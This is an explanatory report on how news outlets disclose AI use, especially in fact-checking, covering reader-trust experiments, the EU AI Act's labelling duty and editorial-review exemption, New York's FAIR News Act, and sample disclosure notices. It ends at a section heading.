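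Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put AI-use disclosures on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted material, and most of the disclosures mentioned this. Even so, 42% of respondents were less likely to trust the story after reading the disclosure, while 30% were more likely to. Readers chose whether to take part, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented, and about 80% of respondents had a university degree. No comparison group read the same stories without a disclosure.

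Trusting News also ran an experiment with 3,995 Americans, who read AI-drafted stories from an invented outlet. Some saw no label and some saw a label stating that no AI had been used. The others saw one of four AI labels, each longer than the last:

1. AI was used.
2. AI was used, and how.
3. AI was used, how, and that a person had reviewed the work.
4. AI was used, how, that a person had reviewed the work, and why the outlet had used AI.

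Among people who saw an AI label, confidence in the outlet rose with the amount of information the label gave. Confidence was still highest among people who saw no label or the "no AI" label. Trusting News concludes that learning about the AI affected people more than any reassurance did. The experiment can't show that the review line itself was reassuring, because the label that included it was also longer, and any extra detail might have had the same effect.

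The penalty also varied with the task. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust by a small but reliable amount, while the drop when AI had drafted the story was too small to distinguish from chance. AI-assisted fact-checking happens behind the scenes, like transcription and document analysis, so outlets shouldn't assume that readers will be indifferent to AI that doesn't write any of the story.

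A second experiment by Trusting News, with 2,008 people, found no reliable drop in trust when outlets disclosed AI summaries or translations. This time the stories came from USA Today and Swiss Info, under their own names, and the disclosures linked to each outlet's AI policy. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Some people also didn't notice the disclosure, so it couldn't inform them or lower their trust. More than 80% saw it when it was beside or below the article, but only 44% did when they had to hover over an icon, as readers of CNET's early AI articles had to.

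Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about detail. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the answers of 34, excluding six who had failed to notice or read at least one disclosure despite being told to read the disclosures. Each person first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight articles with a one-line disclosure, and the other read eight with a detailed one. The detailed version listed the AI's tasks, which in some cases included "fact-check suggestions". It also stated that journalists had reviewed the article, and it gave an address for reporting errors.

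| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Checked the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures lower trust and one-line disclosures don't. The subscription figures are consistent with this, but the evidence on trust is weak. Trust in the articles fell reliably only for lifestyle stories, and people trusted the outlet as much with a detailed disclosure as with none. The study had 34 participants, so a few different answers could have changed the pattern.

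Trusting News tested more than a hundred times as many people, so its result deserves more weight, but both findings could be right. A list of the AI's tasks may remind readers how much it did, while a line about human review may reassure them. Prajod and colleagues put the list and the line in the same text, so their study can't separate the two effects. In interviews, participants who had compared the versions felt the one-line disclosure lacked the assurance of human approval, and 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one.

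In the study by Merle and colleagues, a footnote defined "AI-generated" as text that AI had produced and a person had edited. The story with that label still scored lowest, so mentioning human editing didn't cancel the effect of the word "generated".

None of these researchers varied how well the articles were checked. Readers responded only to a sentence about review, so an outlet that skims its articles can gain as much from that sentence as one that checks every claim.

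### When AI helps to write a fact-check

Published fact-checks seem to remain effective when readers know AI was involved. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury report three online experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks were presented as either human work or AI-assisted. The AI-assisted ones included checks supposedly written by AI alone and checks written by people but retrieved by AI. Reading a fact-check made people better at telling true claims from false ones, even when they knew about the AI and had no positive opinion of it beforehand. In some cases, Republicans also thought a fact-check was less politically biased when they knew AI had been involved.

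Kim and Lee (2025), in *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, compared AI with human experts as fact-checkers of hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as lifestyle, in separate experiments in Korea and the United States. They suggest that AI may be the more effective checker for straightforward news because people see it as objective and unbiased. This finding concerns whom people believe, not whether the AI's checks are more accurate. An AI can look impartial while repeating an error from its sources.

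These results are compatible with the trust penalty because Toff and Simon asked how much people trusted a publisher, while Chae and Tewksbury measured which claims people believed. A reader could think slightly less of a fact-checking organisation for using AI and still accept its finding that a governor's unemployment figure is wrong. Fact-checks also usually give their evidence, so readers don't have to rely only on their trust in the publisher.

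AI-assisted fact-checks stay persuasive, which is good news only if their verdicts are right. He and colleagues found that wrong verdicts from chatbots persuade people too. An organisation whose readers aren't put off by AI has to catch the AI's mistakes itself, because it can't count on readers' suspicion to limit the damage.

### More trust or better-placed trust?

Outlets naturally want to know whether a label raises or lowers trust. For readers, it matters more whether they end up trusting the right articles. Researchers measure this as truth discernment:

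truth discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

A label can lower trust without changing discernment, and it can raise trust while making discernment worse. The table compares three cases.

| | Belief in true items | Belief in false items | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on headlines (Altay and Gilardi, six-point scale) | Down about 0.2 | Down about 0.2 | About the same |
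| "False" label on false headlines (Altay and Gilardi, six-point scale) | No reliable change | Down about 0.6 | Up about 0.6 |
| AI warning on science posts in China (five-point scale) | Down about 0.2 | Up about 0.7 | Down about 0.9 |

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, people who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.3 points higher than false ones. The AI label lowered both ratings by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same. The experiments that UVA Darden describes also found the same penalty for true and false news. A "false" label helped, but someone has to check the headline before applying it.

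The most worrying result comes from China, where an AI label made people believe accurate posts less and false posts more. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated eight posts on food safety and health, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were based on rumours that an official website had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning raised belief in the false posts by 0.7, a figure calculated from the study's published coefficients.

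The warning raised average trust across all eight posts by about a quarter of a point, but it also made people worse at telling the accurate posts from the false ones. A researcher who measured only average trust would have missed the second effect.

The researchers think that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false post that looks factual more believable. The warning may instead have made people less sure. Unsure people tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which would lower ratings of true posts and raise ratings of false ones. Either way, eight posts on two subjects are a small basis for a general rule. The researchers also suggest that the result may reflect more favourable attitudes to AI in China, and nothing similar appeared in the American and British experiments.

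In all these experiments, the researchers attached the AI label without regard to whether an item was true. Half of the labelled headlines in Altay and Gilardi's study were true by design, so a sensible reader would have ignored the label. On a real news site, a label may help readers judge accuracy. In the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, articles classed as AI-generated contained factual errors far more often than those classed as human-written. If that is typical, the trust penalty is partly justified, even though the label can't show a reader which articles contain the errors.

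An article that a journalist wrote and AI helped to check should contain fewer errors than one checked without AI, provided the editor used the AI's flags and still read everything. If a disclosure made readers trust that article less, they would be favoring the less accurate one. None of the experiments described here tested a disclosure about pre-publication checking by itself, so they don't show whether it would lower readers' trust, or by how much.

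### What surveys can show and what experiments can show

Most readers say they want disclosure. In a 2024 Trusting News survey, 94% of respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. According to The Journalist's Resource, 92% would want to know that a person had vetted AI-generated information. More than 6,000 people responded, but they came from the audiences of ten partner organisations, several of which recruited them with info boxes or pop-ups on their own websites. In Toff and Simon's experiment, whose participants weren't drawn from any newsroom's audience, between 81% and 84% favoured disclosure.

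In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), 24 of the 34 people from the campus study also thought governments should regulate disclosure. Their suggestions included a button that opens more detail, a single page on how the outlet uses AI, and a label for articles made without AI.

Surveys can show what people approve of, but agreeing that an outlet should be open takes no effort. Surveys can't show whether the same people would read a disclosure or how they would react to it. Experiments can show what a label causes because they randomly assign who sees it. However, most of them used an invented outlet and asked for reactions within minutes, so they can't show how readers respond after seeing the same disclosure every day for a year.

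People can want disclosure and still trust an outlet less for it. Someone who avoids AI-written news, for example, needs a label to identify it. One of Toff and Simon's participants suggested a format like the nutrition information on food. Most people in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment predicted that an AI label would make them believe a headline less. The 94% figure is therefore a reason to disclose, but it isn't evidence that disclosing will raise trust.

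The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. Among those who had used it for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). People who like using a chatbot may still expect something different from a newspaper.

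Trusting News also found mixed reactions. Readers who used AI at least weekly reacted more positively to disclosures. Readers under 35 used AI more than older people did, yet they were more likely to say that a disclosure made them much less likely to trust the story. Much of the experimental evidence is also old. Altay and Gilardi collected their data in 2023 and early 2024, when AI models made more mistakes than they do now.

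### The cost of being found out

Two American conference papers suggest that hiding AI use to avoid the disclosure penalty is worse for an outlet if readers find out. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), 997 people read news with or without an AI byline. The byline had no reliable effect on credibility, but learning afterwards that the outlet had concealed its use of AI lowered the credibility of both the story and its source. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment that tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosure at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but they trusted the institution as before. Late discovery of the AI use did substantial damage to the source.

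Whether an outlet keeps more trust by disclosing its AI use therefore depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that disclosing reduces trust by D, being found out reduces it by L, and the chance of being found out is p. Staying silent loses less trust on average when p × L is smaller than D. If being found out loses five times as much trust as disclosing, an outlet keeps more trust on average by staying silent when it expects less than a one-in-five chance of discovery.

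Readers probably won't notice undisclosed AI use in most articles. In the public health experiment, people didn't suspect AI when the writing was professional and had no obvious faults. A local newspaper that cares only about its trust scores therefore has good reason not to disclose AI use, and nearly all of those in the study by Russell and colleagues didn't. Readers who want disclosure can't hold its absence against a newspaper if they don't know AI was used.

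## What do laws and newsroom policies require?

A disclosure law can influence an outlet that expects nobody to notice its AI use, because the outlet then risks a fine as well as a loss of trust. The European Union has had such a law since 2 August 2026. New York's legislature passed one in June 2026, but the governor has not yet decided on it. Both cover text that AI has written or altered, so an outlet that uses AI only to check an article usually has no legal duty to say so. What readers learn about that use depends on the outlet's own policy.

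### Who has to label AI text in the EU?

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms.

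For a news article, the deployer is normally the outlet, not the individual journalist, even when a freelancer runs the AI on the outlet's behalf and under its control. A company that only passes on other people's AI content, with no say over how they used AI, is not a deployer. A European newspaper that printed an AI-written supplement from an outside supplier, as the *Chicago Sun-Times* did, might therefore not have to label it, although the supplier might.

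The law also covers outlets outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the AI's output. The Commission's example is posting a deepfake on the open internet. By the same reasoning, an American news site with European readers would have to label its AI-written articles, though a European regulator would find it harder to make the site comply.

"Matters of public interest" covers nearly everything a news outlet publishes, including politics, public services, courts, health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision, and a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares diets for people with a particular disease. The rule does not cover novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

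The label has to be visible without special tools or extra steps. The Commission rules out labels people could easily miss, such as a notice in a menu or the terms of use. CNET's early disclosure, which readers saw only if they hovered over the byline, would almost certainly fail this requirement.

### The editorial-review exemption

An outlet doesn't have to label AI-generated text if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption matters more to news outlets than the labelling duty itself, because most of them say that an editor reads everything.

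The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as "a minimum requirement". The alternative, editorial control, means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its accuracy and the trustworthiness of its sources, and uses that authority in practice.

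Several things that an outlet might call a review don't count:

- correcting spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without evidence that anyone applied it
- automated review
- quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance

The exemption lets an outlet rely on a person's judgement instead of a warning label. The Commission says the labelling rules are meant to reduce deception and misinformation and help people make informed decisions. An editor who only corrects punctuation does not reduce the risk that the AI invented a quotation, so readers would lose the warning without gaining any protection.

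The Commission's guidelines include an example close to *Redazione Zero*, the Italian site run by AI agents. A second AI system reviews and edits the articles, and a human editor checks only the grammar, which is not enough. At *Redazione Zero*, no person approves the articles before they appear. The publisher accepts responsibility for them, but that meets only one of the two conditions, so its articles on matters of public interest need a label.

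The exemption also no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor signs off on an article. An outlet that checks an article and then has a model shorten it has to check the shorter version as well, or label it. A translation qualifies only if a person has reviewed the translation itself. This rule addresses the kind of error found in Rosenbaum's book, where an AI tool that was supposed to polish the prose reworded quotations.

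The other condition is that someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, including the review, whether an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission wants the public to be able to find a name or job title and contact details easily. Unlike the AI label, these can appear in a website's terms and conditions, so a reader who finds a mistake in an exempt article may have to search the legal pages to learn whom to tell.

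### How strict is the test?

As written, the test is stricter than the standard behind many "checked by editors" labels, because it requires fact-checking and a quick skim doesn't count. But the Commission doesn't set out how many claims an editor must check or what to compare them with. In the unemployment example, Outlet B's editor looked up three of the 50 claims in an AI's summary of the governor's press release. The editor did consider the substance of those three claims, but a regulator and the outlet could reasonably disagree about whether the review was cursory.

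CNET's AI-assisted articles are a harder case. More than half needed correcting, but CNET promised that expert editors would review and fact-check them, which is close to the Commission's definition. If the editors did check the substance and missed the errors, the exemption would still have applied, because the test is what the reviewer did, not whether the article was right.

Readers also can't see when an outlet has used the exemption. An unlabelled article could be a journalist's own work, an AI draft that an editor checked thoroughly, or an unchecked AI draft that the outlet illegally failed to label. The outlet decides which of these applies, and a regulator would probably investigate only if someone complained or the article contained a serious error.

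The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the law. The text the Commission approved on 20 July 2026 was still formally a draft. The Commission said it would adopt the guidelines once all the language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from then (European Commission, 2026). The official web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The duty to label didn't depend on their adoption, and deployers have had to comply since August.

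### What the code of practice adds

In June 2026, the Commission also published a code of practice that gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it as evidence of compliance.

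According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), outlets that sign the code's part for deployers agree to have suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to make sure someone holds editorial responsibility. They also agree to keep internal processes proportionate to their size and resources, and to place any AI labels where people will notice them. The code also encourages staff training, record-keeping and a way to deal with missing or incorrect labels, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

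Media companies that qualify as media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 law that protects the independence of the press, may use the exemption by applying their existing review procedures and professional standards. The guidelines contain a similar sentence.

This is sensible for a magazine like *Der Spiegel*, whose checkers already do more than the Commission asks, so a second procedure would only create paperwork. But "existing procedures" can also mean that reporters check their own stories and nobody else does, which is now common. The allowance is probably best read as changing how an outlet proves its review, not how much review it must do, because the guidelines exclude cursory approval and make no exception for the media. A regulator could still be reluctant to tell a newspaper that its long-standing routine isn't good enough.

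An outlet that doesn't sign can prove compliance in other ways, though Garina expects it may face more scrutiny. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If a regulator asks months later, an outlet will find it hard to prove that its editors read everything. The marked-up drafts that magazine checkers keep in case of a lawsuit would be good evidence, because they show which facts someone checked against which sources.

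### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's bill went through a version much broader than the one that passed. The original text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), required a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI had "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". It also had rules for what happened inside the newsroom:

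- Employers had to tell staff when and how they used generative AI to create content.
- A person with the authority to approve, reject or change AI-generated material had to review it before publication.
- Employers couldn't train AI on journalists' work without notice, consent and a chance to bargain over payment.
- The use of AI couldn't lead to layoffs, shorter hours or lower pay.
- Employers had to protect confidential sources and materials from access by AI systems.

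The first version required both human review and a label, whereas in the EU human review makes the label unnecessary. A New York outlet whose editor had checked every fact in an AI draft would still have had to tell readers that AI wrote it.

The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2026 kept only the label, dropping provisions such as the review requirement and the job protections. Its opening findings still mention a strong government interest in preserving "human news work". Both chambers passed it overwhelmingly, according to *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, a commentary from AEI, an American think tank. The law would apply to news content on any subject that is accessible in New York, and the label would have to appear at the top of the page or at the start of an audio recording.

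The attorney general could ask a court to order an outlet to stop breaking the law, without having to prove that anyone had been harmed. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If a court treated each article as a separate offence, the penalties for 50 unlabelled articles would total $246,000.

New York doesn't require the label if the content is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so an unedited AI article probably isn't eligible, while an AI draft that an editor has substantially rewritten may be. An editor could therefore avoid the label by rewriting an article without checking any facts, but would have to keep it after checking every fact and changing nothing. Because the New York exception depends on human writing rather than on checking, as the EU exemption does, it tells a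 reader less about whether the article is accurate.

**Arguments for and against.** Unions were the bill's main supporters. The New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* lists the NewsGuild, the Writers Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among them. NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss argues that outlets can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) includes his comments and quotes several critics.

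Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the state would force news organisations to publish its chosen message. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects editorial decisions much more strongly than advertising. Rottman also fears that officials could use court orders to punish critical outlets. As the bill is written, the order would restrain the violation, so an outlet could presumably end the matter by adding the label. That makes censorship less likely, but an attorney general could still use the bill's subpoena power to investigate only unfriendly newspapers.

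Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, raises the more practical problem that nobody knows what "substantially" means. Schellmann asks whether polishing grammar would be acceptable and whether using a model for research would count. The bill offers no percentage, examples or definition. The EU's wording also leaves gaps, but the Commission has published examples of both kinds.

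Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, and no news report of either had appeared by early December. If she signs it, the law takes effect 60 days later. The evidence on what she will do is mixed. She signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, but given Rottman's point about advertising, that is weak evidence of how she will treat a bill about news. In November, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that AI answers may be wrong. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected that the bill covered all generative AI systems "regardless of context" and might run into constitutional problems. The legislature had passed that bill almost unanimously too, so the FAIR News Act's large majorities don't guarantee her signature.

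### What newsroom policies promise

Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The Guardian* had published AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, and many outlets have followed. Most American newspapers in the study by Russell and colleagues still had no public policy. Existing policies all hold people responsible for the result, but they differ on what outlets should tell readers.

Business Insider allows its journalists to use AI for drafts, possibly without telling readers. Not telling them would be legal in the EU if an editor checked the facts of each article. In New York, under the FAIR News Act, the legality would depend on how much of the AI draft remained in the published article.

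The *Los Angeles Times* has done nearly the reverse, publishing AI content with a notice that its journalists had not reviewed it. The notice may put readers off, and it is fair to ask why an outlet publishes material that nobody has checked. But the notice is often more informative than "checked by editors", because an outlet has no reason to print it unless it is true.

The International Fact-Checking Network requires fact-checking organisations to link to their evidence, whether a person or an AI agent found it. If an AI cites a page that doesn't support the verdict, readers can discover the error by following the link, which they couldn't do from a label about AI use alone.

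Schleuss is right that an outlet can usually ignore its own policy without legal consequences, but union contracts and EU law can give a policy more force. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports that contract negotiations have produced the strongest limits on AI in American newsrooms over the past two years, though these contracts protect staff and readers can't enforce them. In the EU, the Commission lets outlets cite professional standards as evidence that they reviewed a text. An outlet that cites its policy as evidence also has to show that it followed the policy.

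### AI that checks but doesn't write

Under both the EU and New York rules, it matters who produced the words. The table shows how the rules apply to five ways of working, assuming the article concerns a matter of public interest, the publisher accepts editorial responsibility and Hochul signs the bill.

| How the outlet made the article | Label in the EU? | Label in New York? |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist writes it, AI flags possible errors, and the journalist corrects them by hand | No | No |
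| AI drafts it, and an editor checks every fact but changes little | No | Yes |
| AI drafts it, and an editor rewrites most of it without checking the facts | Probably | Probably not |
| AI drafts it, another AI checks it, and no person reads it | Yes | Yes |
| A journalist writes it, an editor approves it, and AI then rewrites two paragraphs | Yes | Probably not |

The first row describes most AI-assisted pre-publication checking, and neither law requires the outlet to tell readers about it. There are good reasons not to require this, since readers don't expect a newspaper to disclose that it used a search engine, and AI checking may make a journalist's article more accurate. But the same row covers editors who read the whole article as well as the AI's flags and editors who read only the flags, and the latter will probably miss more errors.

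The row would change if the journalist pasted in the AI's suggested wording instead of writing a correction. AI would then have altered the text, so in the EU the outlet would have to either label it or have a person review the new wording. A journalist who reads the suggestion and compares it with the source has already done that review.

It is also unclear whether AI-assisted checking qualifies for the exemption. If AI drafts an article, a second AI lists the doubtful claims, and an editor looks up only those, the editor has examined some of the substance but left every unflagged sentence to AI. The Commission rules out automated review, but it doesn't address a person who lets a tool choose what to check. To be safe, an outlet should have the editor check the whole draft and use the flags as an extra. If regulators accept less, an outlet could remove the AI label from an AI-written article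 because of a check that AI largely did.

A fact-check needs no label if an agent finds the evidence and a person writes the article. If the outlet publishes the agent's own explanation, as Caulfield did with several overnight photo checks, the EU rule applies, and the outlet must either label the text or have someone check it properly. Two minutes of checking per photo would be a weak basis for claiming an exemption from labeling.

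Some fact-checking organisations also run chatbots that answer the public's questions about claims. Article 50(4) doesn't cover a reply that only one user sees, but Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. An organisation that builds such a chatbot and runs it under its own name is responsible for meeting this requirement. It doesn't have to tell users how often the chatbot's verdicts are wrong under this rule.

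## What should an outlet disclose about AI in its checking?

An outlet that uses AI to look for errors in its journalists' articles usually has no legal duty to say so, so it must decide what to tell readers. General notices about AI tend to lower trust slightly without helping readers tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones. Disclosure is better justified when readers could act on it, by looking up a doubtful claim or reporting a mistake. By that test, an article needs its own notice when AI replaced part of a person's check. Routine uses can go on a standing page about how the outlet works, and evidence that staff followed the routine belongs in an internal log.

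### Four positions

Outlets should disclose every use of AI in their checking. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* gives the main reasons: audiences ask for disclosure, journalism's ethics codes favour openness, and hiding AI use could damage trust more than admitting it. In Trusting News' research, most people rated disclosure as extremely important for every use except translation, and 43% still wanted it there.

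In her column *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, Navaroli (2026), who directs a centre for journalism ethics at Columbia University, lists her own uses of AI, even the autocomplete that helped her spell "chagrin". She also discloses a failed fact-check. She thought she had read about a journalist who trained a language model on their own blog, and Google's AI summary supported this, but she cut the claim when Gemini couldn't find a source.

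**Outlets should disclose what would matter to a reader.** The *Financial Times* (FT) takes roughly this approach, according to *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025). Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI, so this is an insider's account, based on interviews with 12 FT managers. Under the FT's guidelines, a notice should be more prominent when a process is more automatic, has more impact or produces more of the output, and "when in doubt, disclosure is the default option." The FT doesn't disclose the AI that its search-engine team uses, because readers don't directly see the output. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, would disclose AI editing that changes the substance of an article, but not copy editing or cutting for length.

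**An outlet should disclose its AI use once, in a statement that covers all its articles.** The news site Inquisitr has a page that lists what AI may do in its editorial process. Some readers in Prajod's study also suggested a single statement, which would spare them the same label on every article.

**Outlets don't need to disclose routine tools.** Nobody discloses a web search or a spellchecker. Trusting News is the organisation that argues hardest for disclosure. Even so, its founder, Joy Mayer, thinks outlets probably don't need to disclose that a reporter used ChatGPT as a search engine, according to *What U.S. audiences want newsrooms to disclose about their AI use*, from The Journalist's Resource. She expects the need for notices to shrink as people get used to the tools.

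The table shows what each position implies for three ways of using AI in checking.

| | AI found the sources, and a person read them | AI flagged passages, and a person checked only those | AI gave the verdict, and a person approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose every use | Notice on the article | Notice on the article | Notice on the article |
| Disclose what matters | Usually nothing | Notice on the article | Prominent notice |
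| Disclose for the whole outlet | Standing page | Standing page | Standing page |
| Leave out routine tools | Nothing | Depends on whether flagging counts as routine | Notice on the article |

The sample notices below are original illustrations, not any outlet's wording, and the names and numbers in them are fictional.

### When AI found the sources and a person read them

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot where to find state unemployment rates, opens the official table and checks the governor's figures against it. The reporter has used the chatbot as a search engine. Readers can follow the link to the table and check the numbers, and they gain nothing from learning how the reporter found it. A notice about AI use might even mislead them. When the FT tested AI features with readers, a few assumed that AI had written the article.

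The comparison with a web search doesn't hold when an article depends on what the search didn't find. The University of Göttingen's *Do I Need to Disclose AI Usage in My Paper?* advises researchers to disclose AI that helped them find or screen papers, especially in systematic reviews, which try to cover all the research on a question. The choice of papers affects whether anyone else could reproduce the result. Most news articles don't depend on a complete search, but claims like "the first hospital in Europe to offer the treatment" and "there is no evidence that" do, so readers need to know how thorough the search was.

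A weak notice for the hospital story would be:

> We used AI to research this story.

A stronger one would be:

> We found no European hospital that offered this treatment earlier. A reporter searched with an AI tool in English, French and German on 3 December and read the 14 reports it found. We did not search in other languages or ask health ministries. If you know of an earlier case, please write to Dana Cole, our health editor.

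A reader in Lisbon who remembers an earlier case could see why the reporter missed it and would know whom to tell. For the unemployment story, one sentence on the standing page is enough: "Our reporters use AI tools to find documents, and they read every document they cite."

Navaroli's readers lost nothing by not knowing about her failed fact-check, because the false claim never reached the column. But her editors would benefit from a record that Google's summary had confirmed the claim, since another writer might trust such a summary later.

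### When AI flagged passages and a person checked only those

A tool that flags doubtful sentences changes none of the words, so by Tofel's rule an outlet might treat it as copy editing, like a spellchecker, and disclose nothing. That is reasonable if the editor reads the whole article and uses the flags as an extra. But if the article contains 50 factual statements and the editor looks up only the 6 that the tool flagged, the tool, unlike a spellchecker, has in effect determined which facts get a second check. Readers who rely on the other 44 have good reason to care.

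The Journalist's Resource quotes a notice that *The New York Times* published about a similar process in a video investigation of Israeli bombing in Gaza. An AI tool searched satellite images and marked more than 1,600 possible craters. Journalists then looked at each one and removed shadows, water towers and craters from earlier fighting. The quoted passage doesn't mention craters the tool might have missed.

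The omission does little harm here. The *Times* wanted to establish that Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in an area where it had told civilians to go, and a missed crater could only make its count too low. If it had reported that some district had no craters, missed craters would have been the main risk. An outlet therefore has to ask whether an error the tool missed could make the published statement false, as it could in an ordinary news article.

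Trusting News offers a fill-in-the-blank template for disclosures. It has spaces for the tool, what the tool did, how people checked the result and what the outlet gained, followed by a link to the outlet's AI policy. An outlet that checks only flagged sentences could complete it truthfully like this:

> For this story, we used an AI tool to help find possible errors. We fact-checked its findings, and an editor reviewed them. This allowed us to check more stories. Read our AI policy.

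This is a weak notice because readers couldn't tell from it that 44 statements had no second check. The template has no blank for what people left unchecked, but it can still produce good notices. In Trusting News' *New research* example, reporters used AI to analyse public records, then confirmed the information "by re-reviewing the public records by hand", so readers learn what people checked and what they compared it with.

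A stronger notice for the flagged article would be:

> An AI tool compared this article with the reporter's notes and flagged 6 of its 50 factual statements. Our editor Dana Cole checked those 6 against the original documents and corrected 2. Only the reporter has checked the other 44. If you find a mistake, please write to Dana Cole.

Few editors would want to print that. They could fairly object that a rival whose reporters check their own stories, with no second check, would disclose nothing and look more careful. An outlet can reduce this unfairness by explaining on its standing page that most of its articles get no second check, so that readers see the 6 as an improvement. A better solution is for outlets to agree to the same rule, whether or not they use AI. Fact-checking organisations already do something like this when they join the International Fact-Checking Network and accept its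 duty to link to evidence.

The embarrassment may also be useful. Checking the other 44 statements at two minutes each would take the editor about an hour and a half. That is too long for a weather story, but an outlet that would be ashamed to print the notice on an investigation should probably check them all.

Trusting News found that audiences respond better to descriptions of AI improving accuracy or depth than to descriptions of it producing more content. An outlet might therefore be tempted to fill in the template's blank for what it gained with "catch more errors" instead of "check more stories". It should make that claim only if it has measured the improvement.

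### When AI gave the verdict and a person approved it

Suppose an AI agent researches the governor's claim, rates it "false" and writes up its reasons, and an editor then approves the result. The AI has done the work that matters most to the governor and to readers, so the article needs its own notice. An outlet-wide page isn't enough. Inquisitr's *AI disclosure* says AI tools "may" help with tasks that include checking articles against their sources, so readers can't tell whether AI helped check a particular story. The page gives an email address for questions about how a story was made, but few readers will use it.

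The notice also has to cover what the person did before approving the verdict. *From guidelines to architecture* (Reuters Institute, 2026) quotes Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at the broadcaster Czech Television: "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets." Reviewing AI-assisted work tired staff at the Indian news site Scroll so much that managers limited how much each person has to review.

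Even people inside an organisation can disagree about what counts as review. Lohn and Simon describe the FT's AI-written bullet-point summaries as "journalist-edited", but according to a footnote in the same paper, no FT journalist reviews them before publication. The practice may have changed during the study, but a reader who saw only "human review" couldn't tell which description was right.

Many readers doubt such assurances anyway. Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, cites a six-country survey in which only about a third of people thought journalists always or often check what generative AI produces. A weak notice gives the other two-thirds no reason to change their minds:

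> AI helped to produce this fact-check. Our editors approved it.

A stronger one describes actions that somebody could later confirm or disprove:

> An AI agent researched this claim and proposed the rating "false". Before publication, Dana Cole opened all five sources linked below and compared the figures with the article. We did not repeat the search or ask the governor's office for evidence. Dana Cole is responsible for the rating, and you can write to her if you find an error.

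The governor's staff would notice that the outlet had not asked for evidence, and so would readers who know that fact-checkers normally ask the speaker for it. The outlet might decide to call the governor's office after all.

An outlet shouldn't publish a verdict if nobody opened the sources. Disclosing this doesn't make it fair to accuse someone of a falsehood without checking.

### What goes on the article, on a standing page and in a log

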